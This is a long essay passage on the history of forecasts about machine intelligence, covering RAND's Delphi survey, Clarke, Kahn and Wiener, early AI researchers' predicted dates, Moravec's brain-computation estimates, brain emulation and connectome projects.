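The most impressive results are in communication. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's users type 40 words a minute by imagining moving their fingers on a keyboard, and that the company is aiming for 140 in its speech trial. In 2023 two university teams in California had already decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation.

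Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he rated 79% of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct. The system reads the words aloud in a copy of his old voice, and his caregivers learned to set it up without the researchers. Home use of this kind is a change from the laboratory demonstrations of ten years earlier, although about one sentence in five was still wrong.

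The risks have been tolerable for people who have lost so much. Xing and colleagues report that 14 BrainGate participants had 68 adverse events related to the device in 12,203 days of follow-up, six of them serious. Each person therefore had about two events per year on average, and a serious one every five or six years. About half of all the events were skin problems around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp. A healthy person would need a large benefit to accept brain surgery and these risks.

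### Why the screen came first

No implant has raised a healthy person's general intelligence, and the main trials, which enrol people with paralysis or severe speech loss, do not attempt it. The nearest evidence comes from a 2018 study of memory in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Researchers in North Carolina stimulated the patients' brains with patterns based on their own brain activity, and the patients' scores on short memory tests rose by about 35%. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the result may not carry over to anyone else.

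Vance, in *The Merge*, calls Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor, which matters enormously to a man paralysed from the neck down. But if he asks a chatbot a question, he still reads the reply on a screen like everyone else. Vance's contrast between people who reach AI through chat windows and Arbaugh, who would have it fused into his brain, is therefore misleading.

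Healthy people have little to gain from brain implants so far, because speaking and reading are faster. English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so an implant that types 40 words a minute, or about four characters a second, conveys roughly four bits a second. Speech at 150 words a minute conveys about 15. The eyes also take in a page faster than any implant can deliver one.

Musk and others reply that more electrodes will raise the rate. They may, but the limit may instead be how fast people think. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about ten bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. If so, even a perfect connection could transmit a message no faster than its user could decide what to say. Licklider had called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", and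 he planned for a computer that would compensate by doing more between human decisions.

His partnership needed only a screen, a keyboard and a shared computer, which people could improve every year without surgery. Forecasts of a merger inside the body have been much less accurate. The experts RAND polled in the 1960s expected a direct link between brain and computer that would extend intelligence, and Kurzweil later hoped to avoid the surgery with tiny robots in the bloodstream. A limited form of the link now works for people who cannot move or speak, but the merger remains a forecast for everyone else.

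## Expert polls and professional futurists, 1962 to 1973

Good and Licklider each gave a personal estimate of when machines would think, and readers could not tell how many other specialists agreed. In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, began asking dozens of specialists such questions.

### How the RAND survey worked

Gordon and Helmer (1964) used a Delphi survey for their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers before replying again. The experts did not meet to discuss their answers, because Gordon and Helmer wanted to prevent eloquent or famous members from swaying the rest and to let people change their minds privately.

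They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

In the first round, the science panel listed 49 inventions that seemed both needed and feasible within 50 years. In the second, each member estimated how likely each item was to arrive in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance. They then found the median year and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. In the third round, they told the panel where it broadly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons.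 In the fourth, they passed on some of those reasons and asked again about the items still in dispute.

The quartiles measure how much the experts disagreed, not how unsure each was. If all 15 members of a panel had chosen 1990, both quartiles would have been 1990, even if each member thought the true date could easily be 20 years later.

Across the panels, the gap between the lower and upper quartile dates was on average about as long as the wait until the median date, which fell a third of the way through the gap. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years away in 1964, the quartiles would be around 1988 and 2024. The year by which members felt 90% sure an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year by which they gave it an even chance.

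Opinions drew closer as the rounds went on. For a typical repeated question, the final gap between the quartiles was five-eighths of its original size. But the membership kept changing. Only about 15% of the automation panel's participants answered all four questionnaires, and 42% answered just one.

Gordon and Helmer also reworded questions, sometimes drastically. One item was originally that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". The next version described a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last version, Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The experts agreed more closely on a date for this much easier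 achievement, with a median of 1990 and quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

### What the panels expected of machines

The table compares the main forecasts about intelligent machines with the situation in December 2026. The report shows some medians only as peaks on charts that list the items in order of date. For those items, the table gives the range between the nearest printed dates.

| Forecast | Median year | Quartiles | December 2026 |
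|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation (science panel) | 1971–1975 | – | Good enough for everyday use since the 2010s |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar (automation panel) | 1974–1979 | – | As above |
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | – | Many clerical jobs have gone, but without lasting mass unemployment |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Common in pricing and stock control, while people still make national plans |
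| Widespread robot services, including "household slaves" | 1979–1990 | – | Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but no robot does general housework well |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not reached by 2000, but the best models can probably do it now |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | – | Driverless taxis run in some cities, on ordinary roads |
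| A direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Implants help some paralysed people but do not extend intelligence |
| The same link (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never | As above |

Almost all these dates were too early, some by decades. The automation panel was confident in its IQ forecast. The median was 26 years away, so the usual pattern would have put the quartiles around 1981 and 2007, but the panel's answers were much closer together. If its members' 90% dates were typical, they were 90% sure that such a machine would exist by about 2011. No machine in 2011 could read a whole IQ test and answer it at that level.

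The panels were more cautious about joining brains to computers. Their median dates were later, their members disagreed far more, and at least a quarter of the science panel's answers were "never".

The British computer scientist Donald Michie, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), called language "the graveyard of many well-financed projects", because their designers had assumed that a machine could translate without understanding the subject. In an example he took from the American researcher Terry Winograd, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. "They" means the councilmen if the sentence continues "because they feared violence", but the women if it continues "because they advocated revolution". A translator into French has to know which, since French has different words for a masculine and a feminine "they". Michie concluded that a program would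 need nearly as much knowledge as the authors it translated. Later systems acquired much of that knowledge from huge collections of text, which nobody had in 1964.

### The split over social upheaval

Almost everyone on the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought governments would prevent severe disruption or at least repair it in time.

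Panel members proposed ten countermeasures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. They rated new kinds of employment and retraining highest, and gave a 20% shorter working week moderate ratings. They rated laws to protect household and service jobs from automation lowest, judging them undesirable and almost useless. Gordon and Helmer were gloomier than most of the panel. They thought that only the most able people might be needed to run an automated economy, that earning a living might become "a privilege", and that services might need the protection the panel had rejected.

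One respondent rejected the premise, writing that there was "no relation between level of technology and level of employment". Low US unemployment in 2026 fits that view better than it fits the predicted upheaval. The majority were also right to expect no severe disruption, though government action may not be the reason it was avoided.

### Clarke's chart of the future

Clarke had already published his own dates in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which began as a series of essays for *Playboy*. He wrote in the introduction that his only concern was "with what, not with when" (quoted in Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*), but he ended the book with a chart of inventions running to 2100.

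On an aviation forum, tinerj lists some of its entries: translating machines in 1970, artificial intelligence in 2000, a global library in 2010, robots in 2020, machine intelligence exceeding ours in 2080 and a "world brain" in 2100. The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere* puts the start of artificial intelligence in the late 1990s and the global library in 2005, so these years are approximate.

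Clarke thus left about 80 years between artificial intelligence and machines that surpass people. Good, writing in the same years, expected machines to improve rapidly once they could design their successors. Clarke's forecast for 2080 can't be judged yet, but many AI researchers now expect such machines sooner.

The global library was a good forecast, since by 2010 anyone with an internet connection could search a large part of the world's published information. But Clarke wrote in a 1999 foreword that in 1962 he would have believed that a book-sized object could hold a whole library, but not that anyone could find any word in it instantly. The entries for "artificial intelligence" and "robots" are too vague to score, because before Clarke drew the chart, researchers already had programs they called artificial intelligence and a robot was working in an American car factory.

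Clarke believed that experts usually err by being too cautious. One common mistake, which he called a "failure of nerve", was to have all the relevant facts but refuse the conclusion. His best-known example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued around the time the Wright brothers were building their airplane that no known materials and forces could make a practical flying machine. Clarke himself had been too cautious about space. In a novel he wrote in 1947, the first Moon landing takes place in 1978, nine years after the real one.

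Clarke's examples are mostly things that were declared impossible and then happened, so they cannot show how often bold forecasts fail. His own date for translating machines was decades too early. A later chronology of his, in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*, has AI reaching human level in 2020, which was also too early.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known book by professional futurists of the period was *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener (not Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics). Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute. *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely before the end of the century, including pervasive business use of computers, cheap worldwide communication, automated banking and personal pagers, "perhaps even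 two-way pocket phones".

Kahn and Anthony Wiener were more cautious about thinking machines. They put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of 25 less likely possibilities, along with connecting a brain to a computer to increase mental capacity. Elsewhere in the book they expected computers to match or surpass some of the most humanlike intellectual abilities by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, so this forecast came true if chess counts as one of those abilities.

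In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts score the 100 innovations from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A score of 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted forecasts with an average score of 2 or lower as accurate, and about 45% met that standard. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field.

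This rule is fairly strict. If six judges gave a forecast a 2 and two gave it a 3, the average would be 2.25 and the forecast would fail, even though three-quarters of the judges thought it had come true. Vague wording also made scoring difficult, and the judges disagreed widely about entries such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Albright attributed the forecasts' success in computing to trends already visible in 1967. Parts were becoming steadily cheaper and more capable, which made new uses affordable, and those uses paid for further improvement. Other fields had no trend as long or as steady. The economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, lists failed forecasts, including personal flying platforms, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light cities. He adds that even in electronics the forecasters missed miniaturisation and expected people to use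 terminals connected to a giant central computer.

The 80% figure is little guide to how well people could forecast machine intelligence, because most of the computing entries required only faster, cheaper and better-connected versions of existing machines. Translation and general reasoning needed methods that nobody had yet found, and forecasters could not tell from the falling price of computer parts when someone would find them.

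### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that for each of the 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks they probably meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000. On this reading, they did far worse than untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

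They may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had a good chance. If they gave 90 of them a 65% chance each, they should have expected about 59 successes from those alone. That is still well above 45, so on this reading they would still have been overconfident, though less so.

Muehlhauser's main evidence for the stronger reading is the separate list of 25. The authors called success with those items an even-money bet, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or a 17% to 83% chance. Since they considered these items substantially less likely than the main 100, they should have given everything on the main list more than an 83% chance.

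They may not have been so precise. They denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and many of the innovations were so radical that it is hard to imagine anyone being 90% sure of them. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years, so one mistaken idea counted twice. Nobody polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so we cannot tell whether the authors did worse than their contemporaries would have done. They were probably overconfident, but the size of the error depends on a loosely worded sentence and an unusually strict scoring rule.

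### The dates AI researchers gave

Some of the people who built AI programs were much bolder. In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon declared that "there are now in the world machines that think", as Muehlhauser reports. Newell and Simon had some reason for confidence, because their program Logic Theorist had recently proved theorems from a famous logic textbook. Many early researchers also thought they would find out how people think within a few years.

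Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem and to write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. None of these forecasts had clearly come true by 1967. The chess forecast took 40 years to come true. Machines have now found important proofs, but most psychologists still do not write their theories as programs.

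In 1965 Simon forecast that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Such machines did not exist in 1985 and still do not. He evidently did not expect them to cause mass unemployment, a fear he dismissed at about the same time.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means the 1990s, and the forecast was wrong. In *Life* magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky said that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought the schedule too hopeful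 and commonly estimated 15 years. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of Minsky's views and even weaker evidence of the field's.

Michie's 1973 article contains much better evidence about the field. It reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, which the research project AI Impacts summarises in its *Michie Survey*. Almost none expected human-level machine intelligence in less than 20 years. The rest were split roughly equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

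The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Simon's date was 1985, and the *Life* quotation implied 1978 at the latest. No machine had reached human level by 1992, so the people who chose 20 years were wrong. Those who chose 50 were also too early, though only by a few years so far, and those who chose more than 50 have been right. The poll offered only five answers, with none between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 had to choose one or the other. The true median may therefore have been earlier than 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* accepts that possibility but still finds the group about as cautious as researchers in the polls of the 2000s and 2010s.

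AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* examined a collection of public statements, including six from before 1980. All six predicted a shorter wait than the collection's median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each would have had about an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance that all six did would have been about 1 in 64. But public statements are a different kind of sample from a poll. People who publish a date often have a striking one to offer, and journalists and historians repeat the most striking, whereas a poll also records researchers who would never have volunteered a date.

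The poll came 15 years after Simon's talk, however, and machine translation had disappointed many people by then. The poll shows that specialists in 1972 were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest, but it does not show that they were already cautious in 1957.

Most of Michie's respondents thought that intelligent machines would enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. Asked about the risk that such machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

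## Hans Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power, and attempts to copy the brain

The computer scientists Michie polled in 1972 gave dates without showing how they had reached them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford University and later at Carnegie Mellon, tried to calculate a date. He estimated how much computing a human brain does, then used the falling price of computers to work out when a machine that powerful would become affordable.

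### Moore's law and the case for raw power

In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and forecast that it would reach 65,000 by 1975, which proved about right. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Ten years of growth multiplies the number by 1,024 at the first rate and by 32 at the second. People call the pattern Moore's law, although it describes an industry's progress, not a law of nature. Moravec used a related trend, the amount of computing a dollar buys, which he eventually traced back to the mechanical calculators of 1900. Ray Kurzweil later based his own dates on similar charts.

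Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared AI research with early attempts at flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but "with enough power anything will fly", and builders can improve the wing afterwards. He thought researchers looked for clever shortcuts mainly because their computers were about a million times too slow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) explained that his own program for steering a vehicle by camera took several minutes to process each picture. Comparing two versions took hours, and he could not try ideas that would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower.

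He later used the same argument to explain why AI had made so little progress. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that from the 1960s to about 1990, a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions a second. Computers were improving quickly, but AI researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 ones, so each program got no more power. In the 1990s the figure rose past 100 MIPS, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. The timing fits Moravec's argument, but methods also improved in those years, so the timing does not show how much of the progress came from hardware.

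*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned reply probably written by his adviser, John McCarthy, denied that anyone already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. It also doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even on computers a billion times faster. As a test, it proposed that Moravec show a program that understood one picture, which he should have been able to do if he lacked only speed. By his own figures, a slow computer could do all the processing that human vision applies to one picture in about 160,000 seconds (44 hours), and he had already used several times that much computer time.

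This is a good objection to the claim that researchers already had the right programs, but a weaker one to the claim that they needed faster machines to find those programs, since someone who waits two days for each result can't try many ideas.

### Four estimates and their dates

Moravec revised his estimate several times. The table gives the computing power he thought a human-level machine would need, in operations per second.

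| Year | Power needed | When he expected it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 trillion | For $1 million by 1986 | Far too early |
| 1978 | About the same | For $10 million by 2000 | About right |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | For $10 million before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | Both came early |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In home computers before 2030 | Reached in 2025, by an expensive graphics card |

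The first forecast failed because Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and then tenfold in the next five. The Cray-2, the leading supercomputer of 1985, did about a billion calculations a second, a thousandth of the speed he wanted, at more than ten times the price.

Moravec estimated in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) that the brain has 40 billion nerve cells, each able to switch a thousand times a second, and concluded that it was about a million times as powerful as a typical research computer. He thought ten thousand of the best supercomputers might match it for $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused". Prices had been falling tenfold every five years, so he expected the cost to fall to $10 million in 20 years. By 1998, machines costing tens of millions of dollars did a few trillion operations a second, so this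 forecast was close.

In the same article, Moravec predicted "truly smart machines by 2010" on different grounds. He estimated that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first nerve cell to worms, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had built electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by about 1980, so he expected the next step 30 years later. Like Good, he assumed that engineers would find each stage about as hard as evolution had. No machine in 2010 came near human intelligence.

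His book *Mind Children* (1988) gave separate dates for when a supercomputer and a personal computer would reach 10 trillion operations a second. The first forecast came true by 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than that speed, as Moravec (2004) noted in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The second came true in 2017, when a $699 graphics card passed the same speed. The book also made a forecast about intelligence, which was much bolder than one about the price of hardware. According to the description on LibraryThing's *Mind Children* page, machines would match people at reasoning, perception and action within forty years, or by 2028.

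### From the retina to the whole brain

The best-known version of the estimate appears in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). It starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job, so Moravec could use it to estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of nerve tissue.

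The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image about ten times a second, for a total of 10 million detections a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

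The multiplication by 100,000 is the most doubtful step. Moravec assumed that the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina. In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of nerve cells instead, which gave 10 trillion. He switched to volume because cells in the brain tend to be larger, and that change alone raised the estimate tenfold. By the counts in the 1998 paper, the brain has 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so scaling by cells would have given 1 trillion.

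Moravec thought chess supported his figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so matching Deep Blue at chess would take an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded plausible too.

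In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the American computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's computing power in three ways. One, his own calculation based on the retina, gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Another, multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses a second, gave 10¹⁶.

Merkle's third method was based on the brain's energy use. A nerve impulse travels along an insulated fibre in jumps of about a millimetre, and he calculated that each jump uses at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If about 10 watts of the brain's power go on useful computation, it can make at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. He estimated that a signal passes roughly one synapse per millimetre, so this is also a limit on synapse operations. This limit is useful because it does not depend on what the brain is computing. Merkle settled on a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations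 a second.

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain. Moravec's figure is within a factor of ten of that.

### How much an error changes the date

Moravec believed in 1998 that computing power for a given price was doubling every year. At that rate, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power is about 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by only a little over three years. Even Merkle's thousandfold range covers only about ten years.

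The forecast date depends much more on how quickly computing power doubles. In 1998 AI programs had about 500 MIPS each, a 200,000th of the power Moravec thought necessary, so 17.6 doublings were needed. Computers would reach that power in about 2016 if it doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec's own date, "before 2030", allowed for a slowdown.

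The table compares Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power with the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list and with a popular graphics card. Graphics processors do many simple calculations at once, which suits both image processing and neural networks.

| Year | Fastest supercomputer | Multiple of Moravec's figure | Graphics card and launch price | Share of Moravec's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
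| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 26 | GTX 580, $499 | 1.6% |
| 2020 | Fugaku | 4,400 | RTX 3080, $699 | 30% |
| 2026 | LineShine | 22,000 | RTX 5090 (2025), $1,999 | 105% |

Moravec expected supercomputers to be "more than powerful enough" within a decade of 1998, and they were. LineShine, in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The result for home computers is less clear. After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 now, which would buy an RTX 5090 but not the rest of the computer. But the table counts 32-bit arithmetic. Neural networks can use less precise numbers, and with those the RTX 3080 could already pass 100 trillion operations a second in 2020.

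Growth in computing power per dollar has slowed a lot. According to the table, computing power per dollar doubled about every 2.7 years from 2010 to 2020, then rose by only about a quarter from 2020 to 2025. At the pace of the 2010s, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by nine years.

### Moravec's paradox and the order of arrival

When researchers connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s, they were surprised that the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, while reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, although it feels harder to us. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

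Moravec used evolution to explain why machines could match people more easily at abstract reasoning than at seeing and moving. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do both extremely efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not yet very good at it. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape and advancing computers as a flood rising over it. Arithmetic was already under water, and the flood had reached chess and theorem proving. The peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected to be under water within another half century.

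Moravec expected AI programs to keep improving at reasoning, but he thought they would get common sense only from robots that had first learned to handle the physical world. This differs from the order the paradox might suggest, with reasoning machines first and capable robots much later. The table combines his 1991 dates with the computing power figures from his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*.

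| Period | Comparable animal | MIPS | What the robots would do | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, once programmed | Robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, but no general household robot |
| 2010–2020 | Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from reward and punishment | Common in research, rare in homes |
| 2020–2030 | Monkey | 5 million | Practise tasks in simulation first | Engineers often train robots this way |
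| 2030–2040 | Human | 100 million | Reason like people, or better | AI systems reason well, mostly without bodies |

Moravec accurately forecast the robot vacuum cleaner. He described a machine low enough to fit under furniture that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust, and shops now sell machines that do all of this. He expected its success to pay for dusting and tidying robots, and then for "universal robots" by about 2010, but those did not follow.

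Moravec's paradox has held up better than the order in which he expected machines to gain abilities. As the paradox suggests, AI systems prove famous conjectures while robots still struggle with housework. But AI systems picked up a good deal of common sense from text, without first learning to see and move as a lizard or a mouse does. Social interaction, at least in writing, also proved easier for machines than Moravec thought, since language models can pass as people in typed conversation.

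He also misjudged which methods would work. In 1991 he listed neural networks and "massive parallelism" among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then fail on real problems. Today's leading systems depend on both. By 1998 his view was closer to what happened, and he wrote that learning would become more important as computers grew more powerful.

### What hardware could not supply

Moravec's first generation of robots is a fair test of the idea that ability follows computing power. By 2008 a personal computer roughly matched a 0.1-gram brain, according to the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*. On Moravec's scale that is roughly 5,000 MIPS, the level of his lizard robot. The hardware was on time, but the robot did not arrive by 2010, and computers have since become far more powerful. Problems with hands, sensors and batteries caused part of the delay, but nobody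 had the software either.

Training the language model Llama 3.1, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer with the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain would need about 12,000 years to do that many. But the finished model needs only about 800 billion operations to produce each word or fragment of a word, so the same computer could in principle produce more than 100 a second.

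Moravec saw that engineers could train a program once on a large machine and then copy it into many small ones. He suggested that the large machine might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's computer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 processors, with a combined computing power some 64,000 times his estimate for a brain. The training also needed far more text than the web held in 1998.

Both sides of the 1976 argument were therefore partly right. The methods of 1976 would not have produced today's systems on any computer. But backpropagation gave its most impressive results only once researchers had graphics processors and much larger datasets. Cheap computing was necessary and made better methods much easier to find, but Moravec could use his curve to predict only when the hardware would arrive.

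### Moving a mind into a machine

Moravec expected intelligent machines to outclass people, and in 1978 he described a way for people to keep up. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 nerve cells. It writes a program that models the clump, connects the program to the neighbouring cells, and gives the patient a button that switches between the real clump and the simulated one. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the real cells and starts on the next clump. At the end the whole mind is running on a computer, and the patient can think a thousand times faster, make backup copies and travel as a signal.

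With his figure of 40 billion cells there would be 400 million clumps. At one a second, the operation would last nearly 13 years.

Moravec reasoned that because the patient never loses consciousness, the same person must remain at the end. The possibility of copies makes this harder to accept. If two computers run the program, two people have an equal claim to be the patient, and the fact that the surgery was gradual does not settle which of them is right. There is also a technical difficulty, because Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second was for efficient programs that do the same job as large groups of cells. He admitted that this left only about 1,000 instructions a second for each cell, probably too few to simulate a real one.

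Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University set out what copying a brain would require in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Someone would have to scan a brain in enough detail to see every connection, turn the images into a model, and run the model on a computer. The computing power needed depends on how much detail the model must include. If it only has to track when each cell fires, then 10¹¹ cells with 10⁴ connections each, updated 1,000 times a second, require about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million computer to reach that speed by 2019. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches would take about 10²² operations a second, which they expected from a computer at that price in 2033. Adding the cell's chemistry would take about 10²⁵, which they expected in 2044.

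They presented these dates as extrapolations, not promises of an emulation. The first date was too early, because the American supercomputer Frontier, which passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, cost about $600 million. Their range also shows how much harder it is to copy a brain than to match one. Moravec's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful, but uncertainty about what to copy makes their estimates vary by a factor of ten million.

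### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram was much more confident. In July 2009 he told a conference in Oxford that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. Markram, who had started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, wanted to rebuild a real brain cell by cell rather than evolve an artificial one in hardware, as Hugo de Garis wanted to do.

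In 2015 his team published a simulation of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 nerve cells and 37 million synapses. A human brain has nearly 3 million times as many cells. The team had measured only a small sample of the connections and filled in the rest with statistical rules. Nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019, and Blue Brain ended in 2024.

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and it shifted towards shared tools and data. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million. It did not produce what Markram had forecast, but it left useful results: detailed brain atlases, a research platform called EBRAINS,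 and models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations.

### Wiring maps and simulations since 2024

A connectome is a map of the connections between nerve cells. Biologists published the first nearly complete one in 1986, for a worm with 302 nerve cells. Decades later, simulations still reproduced only parts of the worm's behaviour. A connectome shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each affects the next or how the connections change with experience.

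In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million synapses. A companion study turned the map into a simple simulation. When the researchers activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which cells would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This is probably the best evidence so far that wiring can predict behaviour, though only for a few simple actions.

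Maps of mammal brains cover tiny samples. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, containing about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 2 zettabytes, or 100 million disks of 20 terabytes each. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with more than 500 million synapses. The project had also recorded the activity of many of the cells while the mouse watched films. Combining the map with the recordings should help researchers work out how wiring produces activity.

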